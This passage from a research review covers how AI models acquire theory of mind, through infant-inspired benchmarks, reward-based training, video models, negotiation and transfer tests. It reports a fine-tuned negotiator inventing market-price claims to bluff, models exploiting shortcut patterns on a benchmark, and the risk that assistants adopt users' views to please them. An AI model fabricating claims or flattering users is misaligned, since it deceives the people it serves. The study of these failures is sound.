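In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) pointed out that earlier evaluations such as ToMnet's had used the same kinds of episodes for training and testing. Their benchmark uses short animations modelled on experiments with infants to test whether a network has learned something more general. In one experiment, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer if the hand reached to the left again, now for the bear. Longer looking is a sign of surprise, so they seem to have expected the hand to reach for the ball in its new place.

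In the benchmark's version, an agent, shown as a simple shape, moves to the same object eight times. The two objects then swap places, and the agent moves either to the same object in its new place or to the other object in the old place. A network passes if its largest prediction error during the clip, used as the measure of surprise, is higher when the agent moves to the other object. Guessing would give 50%. Other tasks cover whether preferences belong to particular agents, what agents do when an object is out of reach, whether they take efficient paths, and whether they use a key only when a barrier blocks their way.

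The networks first trained on 28,000 simpler episodes, all showing expected behaviour. In some, an agent walks to a single distant object, and in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. A network has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode to pass the preference test. Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks inspired by ToMnet, two that predict actions and one that predicts the next video frame. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) later compared these networks with an inverse planning model they had built by hand.

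| What the network should expect | Actions, simple network | Actions, recurrent network | Video frames | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents prefer objects, not places | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| Preferences belong to one agent | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| Agents change goal if theirs is out of reach | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| Agents move efficiently | 88.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% | 96.0% |
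| Agents use a key only when they need it | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 98.5% |

The two recurrent networks, which read an episode step by step, tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. The simple network scored far below chance on preferences because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place, the opposite of what infants expect. Even the better scores on efficiency came partly from a tendency to predict the shortest path. The recurrent networks still predicted it for agents that had consistently moved inefficiently, and scored only 56.5% and 50.1% on that part of the test.

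All three networks had learned their training tasks well without acquiring the expectations that infants have. The main weakness of training by prediction is that several rules can predict the same training data, and the objective does not favour the one about goals. A defender could reply that these networks were small and had seen only moving shapes, whereas infants tested in the laboratory already have months of experience of people.

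Later results are mixed. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, tested 11-month-olds on the benchmark. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that the infants expected agents to act towards objects, while the networks often predicted that agents would head for places. It also mentions a self-supervised model from 2024 that had trouble attributing goals too. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a video transformer, a newer kind of network, matched infants more closely than the recurrent networks had, though their analysis of its errors still found problems.

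The hand-built model did so well because its built-in assumptions closely match what the benchmark tests. It assumes that each agent has preferences and some degree of efficiency, updates its estimates of both after every clip, and rules out objects that the agent can't reach. The scores therefore show how useful these assumptions are, but not how a network could learn them. The benchmark also covers only goals and preferences. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* adds beliefs and social ties.

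### Rewarding explanations instead of predictions

In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write down several hypotheses about a person's goal or belief and give each a probability, instead of predicting an action. A separate scorer, which can be a planning program or another language model, estimates how likely the person's recorded actions would be under each hypothesis. The model earns a high reward if its hypotheses explain the actions well. Because the reward is based on recorded actions, nobody has to label what the person was thinking.

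Suppose the model lists hypotheses *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ with probabilities *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ that add up to 1. Its reward for explaining the actions *a* is

*R* = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log[P(*a* | *m*ᵢ) × P(*m*ᵢ)] − Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ.

The part before the minus sign averages the log of likelihood times prior, weighted by the model's probabilities. It favours putting all the probability on the single best hypothesis. The rest is the entropy of the probabilities, which favours spreading them across hypotheses.

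In the earlier example, Mark walks to the cabinet with probability 0.6 if he wants the water glass and 0.1 if he wants the cupcake. If each goal has a prior of 0.5, likelihood times prior is 0.30 for the glass and 0.05 for the cupcake.

| Stated probabilities (glass, cupcake) | Weighted log | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | −2.10 | 0.69 | −1.41 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | −1.74 | 0.61 | −1.13 |
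| 0.86, 0.14 | −1.46 | 0.41 | −1.05 |
| 1.00, 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.00 | −1.20 |

The best reward goes to 0.86 and 0.14, which are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. This is no accident. If *p*ᵢ is the exact posterior and *Z* is the sum of likelihood times prior over the listed hypotheses, here 0.35, the same reward can be written as

*R* = log *Z* − Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

The last sum is zero when the stated probabilities equal the posterior and positive otherwise, so the reward can't exceed log 0.35, or about −1.05. Overconfidence and excessive caution both lower the reward.

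*Z* depends on which hypotheses the model lists, so the model can also improve its score by replacing a poor hypothesis with one that explains the actions better. The formula assumes that the hypotheses are different, so the training has to rule out duplicates. Otherwise, listing the glass twice at 0.5 each would score −0.51, which is higher than the score for the correct answer.

The model makes 32 attempts at each example, and group relative policy optimization makes the better ones more probable. The scorer is needed only during training. Afterwards, the model outputs its hypotheses and probabilities directly, without calculating likelihoods.

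### Four experiments and a human study

Two of the experiments take place on a 10-by-10 grid, where a simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other. In one, the model looks at a picture of the person's path so far and answers a two-option question about which object the person has in mind. In the other, the model infers the goal again at every step so that a robot can help. Speedup measures how much the robot helps. If a task takes the person 100 steps alone and 80 with the robot, the speedup is 100 / 80 − 1, or 25%.

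The other two experiments use simulated households. One uses questions from *MMToM-QA*. In the other, a helping task, the robot watches someone do a chore such as setting the table or loading the dishwasher, and fetches what it predicts the person will need.

| Experiment | Small model | Before training | After training | Best general model | Best AutoToM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 92.3% | 83.7% (Gemini-3-Pro) | 57.3% |
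| Grid help (speedup) | Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.1% | 24.5% | 1.0% (Qwen3-VL-235B) | not tested |
| Household questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8% | 77.8% | 73.5% (GPT-5.2 with reasoning) | 80.2% |
| Household help (speedup) | Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% (Gemini-3-Flash) | not tested |

AutoToM, which does inverse planning when it is asked a question, reached 80.2% on the household questions only when it used Gemini-3-Flash. With Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 51.0% and used about five times as much computation per question as the trained model. Zhang and colleagues left it out of the helping tasks because it was too slow. The trained models need hardly more computation to run than the same models without the training, though the training used four high-end graphics processors for the grid and eight for the households.

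Some of the comparisons give MindZero an advantage. In the grid helping task, only its prompt explained that the person always goes to the nearer of the two objects first. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash got no speedup in that task because their guesses kept changing, which made the robot turn back and forth. On the grid questions, the untrained models scored below chance, so part of the gain may come from learning to read the picture. The researchers built the household training questions in the same two-option format as the test. The helping tests were small, with 20 episodes on the grid and 16 in households. One of the two household test apartments also appears in the list of training apartments.

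The training worked better for some models than others. Llama-3.2-3B, the best of the small models on the household questions, improved only from 2.3% to 4.3% at helping. It could not write its hypotheses in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on samples from a larger untrained model. It seems to have learned that model's poor guesses along with the format.

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter on the household helping task by removing them one at a time. Without the entropy term, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 5.2%, because the model put nearly all its probability on one goal too early. With a single hypothesis, it fell to 10.3%. Without the prior, it fell only to 17.0%, but the prior is still useful because it marks some goals as implausible. Otherwise, a model can make almost any action look likely by inferring that the person wants every object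 in the flat.

Finally, twelve students at Johns Hopkins University did four of the household tasks by controlling a character in the simulator. The trained Qwen3-4B sped them up by an average of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the untrained version, which slowed people down on two tasks. Gemini-3-Flash achieved 23.4%. The difference between Gemini and the trained model was not statistically significant, but a gap this small would have been very hard to detect with standard errors above six points. The training did carry over from simulated behaviour to people's behaviour, at least when people pursued the same kinds of goals in the same simulator.

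### What people still supply

MindZero removes the labels, but people still provide a good deal of the knowledge that the labels would have contained.

| | Grid | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the actions | a planning program | Qwen3-235B, a large language model |
| Prior | the same for every hypothesis | judgements by the same language model |
| Goals to choose from when helping | pairs of eight objects | five kinds of task, eleven kinds of object, five destinations |
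| What the model receives | a picture (and text) | text only |
| Behaviour in training | simulated | simulated |

The planner suits the grid well because a shortest-path program also controls the simulated people. In the households, the scorer, Qwen3-235B, brings social knowledge from its general training on text that people wrote. The small model trained on its likelihoods probably did not simply learn to copy it, because the small model answered 77.8% of the household questions correctly, while Qwen3-235B answered 54.5% when asked directly and 67.5% with AutoToM. Qwen3-235B also gave a smaller speedup when helping, 12.3% against 19.1%. As with LIMP, the language model seems better at reasoning forwards than backwards. The new objective makes better use of social knowledge that the language model already has.

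Behaviour also doesn't always reveal what someone believes or wants. As with Mark's walk to the cabinet, different combinations of goal and belief can make an action equally likely, and then only the prior can distinguish between them. Further actions often help, but many beliefs and feelings have no visible effect while someone is watching, and a model can learn nothing about these from the reward beyond what is in the prior. This problem seldom arises in MindZero's experiments, because everything on the grid is visible to everyone, the helping tasks are about goals, and only the household questions involve false beliefs.

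So an objective can replace mental-state labels where a good scorer exists. It may not need much data either, since the household helping task used only 20 training episodes, or 968 time steps. But these episodes came from a simulator that records every object and action exactly. To learn this way from ordinary video, a model would first need an equally reliable record of what happens in it. Zhang and colleagues also note that their method does not yet cover what people think about each other's minds.

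### Learning from ordinary video

Another possibility is to train on raw video and hope that an understanding of people emerges along with an understanding of everything else. Most multimodal models don't do this, since their training score covers only text. V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and another, the predictor, uses them to predict the lists for the hidden parts. The training minimizes

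| predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder′(hidden part) |,

where encoder′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because the model predicts these lists and not the pixels themselves, it can ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA on pairs of clips, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. As in the infant benchmark, the model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip. It passed 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, and 66% and 62% of the time on two others. Multimodal models that were current in 2024, and a video model that predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Even a version of V-JEPA trained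 on 128 hours of unique video scored over 70% on every property tested in IntPhys.

Developmental psychologists have proposed that people are born with, or develop very early, "core knowledge" of both objects and agents. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire core knowledge of objects from a general learning principle. By analogy, a network might also learn about goals and beliefs from watching people. But V-JEPA was close to chance when objects collided or blocked each other, and understanding people depends heavily on interactions. It also processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, which is too short to show even Sally leaving the room in the Sally-Anne false-belief test.

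The physics results depend on the test. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) used IntPhys2, a newer benchmark with more realistic lighting and moving cameras. The 128-hour model from the earlier study scored 54%, a larger V-JEPA model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, and people scored 96%. To test whether the kind of footage was the problem, the researchers also trained a model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, but it scored 50%. They suspect that a learner also needs information about its own movements and actions.

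Neither study tested V-JEPA on goals or beliefs. The infant benchmark would be a natural first test, since it uses the same measure of surprise. For now, the case for such models rests on the analogy with physics.

More direct evidence comes from video generators, which also learn to produce plausible video, though with the help of text. *MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven of them a picture and a sentence about what a person in it perceives, believes or wants, without mentioning any action. If a man believes that something is in a box, the video should show him opening that box, even if the picture shows the thing somewhere else. The benchmark has 744 such prompts, pairing each of 372 pictures with two different states of mind. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos, and its judgement of whether the action fitted the state of mind matched that of a panel of ten experts on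 92 of 100 videos.

The best generator, Google's Veo 3.1, showed a fitting action in 59.5% of its videos, and the worst, LTX2.3, in 11.9%. Yet LTX2.3 scored higher for plausible physics and common sense, with 4.5 out of 5 to Veo's 4.0. The task should be easier than those above, because the prompt states what the person believes or wants and the generator only has to work out what they would do. Learning to produce convincing video evidently does not guarantee even this ability.

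Li and colleagues attribute many of the failures to an "omniscient bias", in which characters act on what the picture shows instead of what they believe. GPT-4V had made the same kind of mistake on the household questions. But a video also counts as wrong if the character does nothing relevant, which may happen often with generators that are usually given prompts describing an action. Veo 3.1 also scored almost as low on desires (61.6%) as on beliefs (58.3%), so confusing a character's beliefs with reality can explain only part of its errors.

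## The view that models must learn by interacting with others

A model that answers a question about Sally predicts where she will look for her marble, but its answer changes nothing in the scene. Someone who lives with Sally has to notice that she didn't see the marble being moved, decide whether she would want to know, and tell her before she searches the basket. Her reaction then shows them whether they judged her correctly.

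Supporters of interactive training argue that dealing with people is a separate skill that models won't learn from questions or recordings, so the training objective should reward success with others. Sap and colleagues already listed interaction among their possible remedies. MindZero's models later helped people, but they learned from recorded behaviour, so nothing they did in training affected what anyone did next.

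### Predicting a partner and responding to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the faults of current benchmarks, distinguishes literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, or to describe their beliefs, wishes and feelings. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour. Nearly all the tests described so far measure only literal theory of mind.

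The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the reward that an agent misses by not playing the best strategy against its particular partner:

Δ = Σₜ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ).

Here *r*ₜ is the reward that the agent earns in round *t*, and *b*ₜ is what the best strategy would have earned.

In Riemer and colleagues' main example, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so playing paper every time earns 100 points. A model that chooses evenly among the three moves wins about as often as it loses and ends up near 0. Its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is therefore about 100, or 1 per round. The researchers found that common open models played roughly like this, although after a few rounds the models could predict that the opponent would play rock again.

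Choosing evenly is the game's Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it. It is sensible against a stranger who may be very clever, but it ignores everything the model has seen its opponent do.

The table gives results against opponents who always played the same move (rock, paper or scissors). The third column shows how much regret each player would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

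| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program with a table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The researchers used separate prompts for predictions and for moves, so the models had to connect the two themselves. The language models in the table date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The example still shows that a high literal score does not guarantee a good response, even when the right response is obvious.

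### The gap in shared tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Two or three agents usually share a simulated house. Each has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent might put a bowl on a table while another has to confirm that it is there. The second agent can do this only if it has seen the bowl or someone has told it.

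The functional score is the share of attempts in which all the objects end up as required. The literal score comes from questions asked at the end, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. To make sure the agents could handle the physical side of each task, the researchers kept only tasks that agents completed when every agent had all the private information.

| Model | Standard set: functional | Standard set: literal | Hard set: functional | Hard set: literal |
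|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard set, none of the seven models tested completed any task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 of them to poor coordination. In one failure, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to a teammate it could not reach, then told a reachable teammate something irrelevant.

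The hard set exaggerates the gap, though. A coding agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. Selecting for failed tasks lowers the functional score but not necessarily the literal one. On the standard set, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered questions correctly. This is possible because a task counts as complete once the objects are in place, whether or not the agents know what their teammates know. Judging by the standard errors, each score is based on only about 40 tasks.

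*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) added body language. In its benchmark, MOSAIC, two characters stand in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. Marie knows which one, but the other character, Participant, does not. He receives whichever box he is closer to after ten rounds, and Marie's role is either to help or to mislead him. Both can move, turn and change their facial expression in every round, and in three rounds he asks her a question. The same model controls both characters. It receives a picture from the character's viewpoint and a written list of beliefs and positions.

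The researchers also told the model how much Marie should consider Participant's beliefs. If she wants to keep the reward from him but does not consider what he will infer, she should walk towards the box with the reward and reveal where it is. If she does consider it, she should lead him to the empty box. The score is the share of trials that end as expected, and chance is 0.5.

None of the 11 open multimodal models, all with under 15 billion parameters, scored significantly above chance in any of the four conditions. Most did not produce consistent signals. When playing a helpful Marie, InternVL3.5-14B moved and looked towards the right box, but its Participant ignored her. Some models headed for the same box wherever the reward was. In one trial with Qwen3-VL-8B, Marie correctly told Participant where the treasure was. He acknowledged this but neither updated his preferences nor went to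 that box.

PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-specified theory-of-mind module, scored between 0.84 and 0.92 in three conditions and 0.70 when it had to deceive. Its planner uses explicit estimates of both characters' beliefs and preferences to choose movements and expressions, and a language model handles the conversation. In one successful deception, Marie approached the box with the reward but looked displeased beside it, then said she preferred the other box, and the participant chose that one.

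This seems to be only limited evidence for explicit representations over interactive training. Yan and colleagues included PCM-LLM to show that the task is feasible, and they warn that it is not directly comparable with the multimodal models. Its planner chooses movements directly, whereas the multimodal models had to write each movement in a fixed text format. Three of them failed to reach either box in most trials, and we can infer little about their theory of mind from that. No people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

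The researchers then fine-tuned two InternVL models to imitate PCM-LLM's actions step by step. Both got worse at cooperating but better at deliberate deception, where the 8-billion-parameter model improved from about 0.4 to 0.7 and the 14-billion-parameter one improved slightly. However, no score for either model is listed as reliably above chance in the significance tests, and Participant still tended to go against Marie's signals even when she was helping. Yan and colleagues suspect that copying single steps cannot teach a skill that depends on a whole series of them. They suggest rewarding the model for the box that Participant finally chooses, but have not tested this.

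### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning on question sets rewards a model for matching the recorded answer. In interactive training, the model talks or plays with a partner until the episode ends, and the reward depends on what it has achieved. For a buyer haggling over a price, the reward can be

*r* = (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*) / (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ),

where *p* is the agreed price, *p*ₘₐₓ is the worst price for the buyer in the bargaining range and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the best. Suppose that the seller lists a bicycle at $275 and the buyer's target is $209. Paying the full $275 earns 0, paying $242 earns 0.5, and paying $209 or less earns 1.

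This reward gives no credit for a correct belief by itself. A buyer who works out that the seller is desperate but still pays $275 gets a reward of 0, while one who is completely wrong about the seller but happens to hold out for $209 gets 1. As with MindZero, the training needs no mental-state labels, but the model gets only one number for a whole conversation, so it can't tell from the reward which message, or which guess about the seller, made the difference.

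Interactive training also needs partners. In self-play, copies of the same model take both sides, so partners are easy to supply and improve along with the model. But the copies may develop habits that work only with each other. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with Deal or No Deal, a written game in which two players divide up objects that they value differently. They repeatedly fine-tuned a language model on its more successful games against itself. The fine-tuned model scored 14 to 17 times as high as the original in self-play, and 2.5 to 6 times as high with human partners. The skill carried over to people, but the smaller gain suggests that some of what the model learned suited only its own way of playing.

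SocialRL training is also text-only but covers a wider range of games. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train the small model Qwen3-4B to negotiate on someone's behalf. They trained a separate copy for each of six games and rewarded only the final outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | What the players negotiate | Before training | After training | GPT-5.5 |
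|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | who gets which objects | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | food, water and firewood for camping | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | the price of a second-hand item | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | salary and other terms of a contract | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Calendar | the time of a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | the price of a purchase | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |
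| Average | | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.708 |

The trained copies averaged about the same as the much larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Changes in their behaviour explain much of this. The untrained model tended to agree too readily, a weakness not limited to small models. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the source of the Calendar and Marketplace games, cites earlier research in which agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. In one Craigslist game with the prices given above, the untrained buyer opened at its target of $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and settled at $190. In Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its budget or the most it would pay, and training almost eliminated this.

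Outcome rewards can strengthen only behavior a model already produces. The untrained model opened below its target price in only 3% of Craigslist games, so reinforcement learning alone did not help in that game. Hua and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on examples for both price games, so interaction did not entirely replace curated data.

The fine-tuned buyer also cited market prices more often, in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7% before fine-tuning. The game provides no information about market prices, so the model made up some of these claims. It has no reason to stop, because the reward depends only on the price. Hua and colleagues count this bluffing as a limitation. Bluffing well may well require some theory of mind, but few people would want an assistant to acquire theory of mind this way.

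### Winning without modelling minds

These results do not show that the negotiators understood their partners better. Opening low and conceding slowly is a good strategy against almost any seller. Similarly, the simple program that beat the language models at rock-paper-scissors only kept a table of moves and results. An opponent who always plays rock has no changing beliefs to track, so even perfect play against one reveals little about theory of mind in the usual sense.

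In some games, an agent can win without adapting to its opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent. Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, relied mainly on such a strategy and did not model how each opponent thought.

Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves. They accept that it needs no explicit model of a mind, since an agent without one can in principle behave in all the same ways as an agent with one. To find tasks that require adaptation, they suggest taking the best strategy against one partner and measuring its regret against another. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is best against someone who always plays rock. Its regret is 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, or 1 on average. A game where this average is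 close to 0 rewards the same behaviour with everyone, so success in it doesn't show that an agent can adapt to people.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, argues that working well with others requires explicit reasoning about what they know, intend and conceal, and that researchers should measure this reasoning directly, not only outcomes.

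In a further experiment with four of the games, Hua and colleagues prompted the model to infer what its counterpart wanted, choose an action and predict the reply. They also fine-tuned it on demonstrations by GPT-5.2 that included these steps, and compared this with fine-tuning on actions alone.

| Method | Average score in four games |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.454 |
| No training, but prompted to infer and predict | 0.353 |
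| Fine-tuning on actions | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuning on inferences, actions and predictions | 0.546 |

Practice in reasoning about the other side helped in all four games, although more than half of its advantage over practice with actions alone came from one of them, Craigslist. The trained models that predicted the counterpart's next action more accurately also negotiated better, but how accurately they inferred the counterpart's preferences made little difference. The untrained model already inferred preferences correctly 62% of the time, but it seems to have lacked the ability to predict from them what the counterpart would do. Riemer and colleagues describe a similar gap.

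The copies trained on outcomes averaged 0.584 on the same four games in the main experiment, with no instruction to reason about minds. Explicit theory of mind is therefore useful in negotiation but apparently not necessary for doing well. The comparison is rough because the Craigslist copy also had examples to learn from.

Larger models may not need extra training to use what they know. In *SOTOPIA-TOM*, YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three to five agents in written workplace scenarios, where each agent has to share some facts and keep others private. In one, a human resources agent helps to plan layoffs but must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave. Prompting GPT-4o to track the other agents' beliefs raised its overall score from 15% to 40% and cut its serious privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7%. Of the four prompting methods tested, this one gave the highest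 overall score on five of six models. The same kind of prompt had made the small negotiator worse. Like the earlier experiment on attention heads, GPT-4o's gain suggests that general training had already supplied some of the ability. But the best model, GPT-5, reached only 62%.

### Benefits to users

Better theory of mind should make an assistant more useful to people. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, using GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried two prompting methods, fine-tuning on theory-of-mind stories and, for Llama only, reinforcement learning on such stories. All of these raised scores on existing benchmarks. The researchers adapted the methods to conversation, for example by replacing the main character's name in the training stories with "I".

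In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, coding and editing, no method produced a significant improvement. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's physics score by 6.6 points. The methods worked better in counselling and emotional support. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score on one counselling benchmark from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but significant gain. Llama's results were mixed, and both kinds of training significantly lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

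The researchers then asked 100 people to discuss a problem of their choice, such as a job crisis or pressure at university, over three rounds. In each round, participants ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of one model. They ranked GPT-4o with the better prompt first 29.1% of the time and the ordinary version 21.9% of the time, but the overall differences between versions were not significant for either model. Gong and colleagues suggest the improvements were too small for users to notice. Three rounds may also be too few for an assistant to benefit from understanding someone better.

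The study partly supports the case for interactive training. It shows that methods developed to answer an onlooker's questions do little to help people in conversation, but it did not test a model trained by interaction. Such training may not be the only remedy, since MindZero's trained model also helped people after learning only from recordings.

One difficulty with training on conversations with users is that an assistant usually hears only the user's account of other people. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) built a text-only test of this in *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*. A language model plays several characters, one of whom has a hidden motive. For example, a colleague who offers help may be supportive or trying to undermine the user. The simulated user then describes the events to an assistant, which has to work out the motive. The researchers know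 the right answer because they assigned the motive, whereas they could rarely establish the motives of real colleagues.

When ten people read the user's first message, their majority answer was right 88% of the time. None of the 12 models did better than 81%. Models generally did better when they read the events themselves instead of the user's account. They did worse when one sentence added to the simulated user's instructions inclined the user towards the wrong motive.

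More conversation did not reliably help. An assistant could ask questions, but a longer exchange also gave it more chances to adopt the user's view. Using the user's approval as the training reward could make this worse, since agreeing with someone's suspicions is an easy way to please them. A reward for identifying the hidden motive would avoid that. *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google already uses the test to guide its model development. Rewarding the model for identifying the motive would again reward a correct mental-state answer, though one it has to reach through conversation. It would not teach the assistant what to do with the answer, such as how to tell users that a colleague they distrust is probably trying to help.

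## Do the gains from training carry over to new tasks?

Most of the gains from training described so far were measured on tests that resemble the training data. But someone who understands that Sally is wrong about where her marble is can also understand that a colleague is wrong about the time of a meeting. If training gives a model theory of mind, and not only practice with one type of question, its scores should also rise on tests that other people built in other ways, an effect researchers call transfer.

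Two studies trained the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reached opposite conclusions about transfer.

### Gains that stayed with the training data

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (July 2025), Sarangi and Salam used three text datasets. HiToM covers nested beliefs about moved objects, FANToM contains conversations that some characters partly miss, and ExploreToM contains program-generated stories. They trained one copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of these datasets, with 900 examples per dataset. Their main test of transfer was OpenToM, which they hadn't used to train any copy. Its stories are longer and were written by a language model. They also involve moved objects, but some questions require a further inference, such as whether a character would think that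 a container has become fuller.

They also held back some FANToM questions. In training, the model chose between two answers about what a character believed. In the test, it had to list all the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question.

| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM | HiToM | OpenToM (unseen) | FANToM lists (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning step by step) | 57.5% | 27.0% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
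| HiToM | 56.9% | 18.5% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | 91.5% | 41.7% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 85.1% | 14.5% | 37.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| HiToM and FANToM | 59.5% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| HiToM and ExploreToM | 83.2% | 24.0% | 81.2% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| All three | 81.1% | 92.0% | 81.2% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

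Every copy improved greatly on the datasets it had trained on, but none clearly improved on OpenToM. OpenToM scores are based on about 600 questions and have a standard error of around two points, so the differences from 59.2% could easily be chance. The list questions are better evidence, because they use the same kind of conversation as the training questions. The copy trained on FANToM alone got 91.5% of the two-option questions right, yet did slightly worse than the untrained model at writing lists. If it had learned to track who knew what, it should have been able to use that skill in both formats.

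Part of the gain on FANToM may have little to do with theory of mind. The untrained model scored 27%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have systematically preferred the wrong option. Reversing that preference alone would have raised its score to 73%.

As in Lu and colleagues' experiments, Sarangi and Salam's trained model did especially well on HiToM's fourth-order questions. Before training, it answered 65.8% of first-order questions and 34.2% of fourth-order questions correctly. After training on only the first three orders, it answered 73.3% and 94.2% correctly. Sarangi and Salam concluded that it had exploited patterns in the stories.

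### A rule for answering HiToM

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found the same reversal and identified a rule that may explain it. The rule is to answer with where the object was when the outermost person in the question left the room. In "Where does Emma think Benjamin thinks Aiden thinks the pear is?", the outermost person is Emma. They report that this rule answers 95% of HiToM questions correctly, and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

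The rule is easy to try on a sample story published with the *HI-TOM* dataset (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Five people start in a workshop, and nobody comes back after leaving. The original ends with deceptive messages, omitted here.

| Event | Where the pear is |
|---|---|
| Everyone enters the workshop | red chest |
| Emma moves the pear and leaves | blue suitcase |
| Charlotte leaves, then Benjamin | blue suitcase |
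| Aiden moves the pear and leaves | blue crate |
| Isabella moves the pear and leaves | red chest |

A solver could answer the question about Emma by reasoning from Aiden, who thinks the pear is in the crate because he put it there. Benjamin left before that, so he thinks Aiden thinks it is in the suitcase. Emma left even earlier, when the pear was in the suitcase, so the answer is the suitcase. The rule gives the same answer without considering Benjamin or Aiden.

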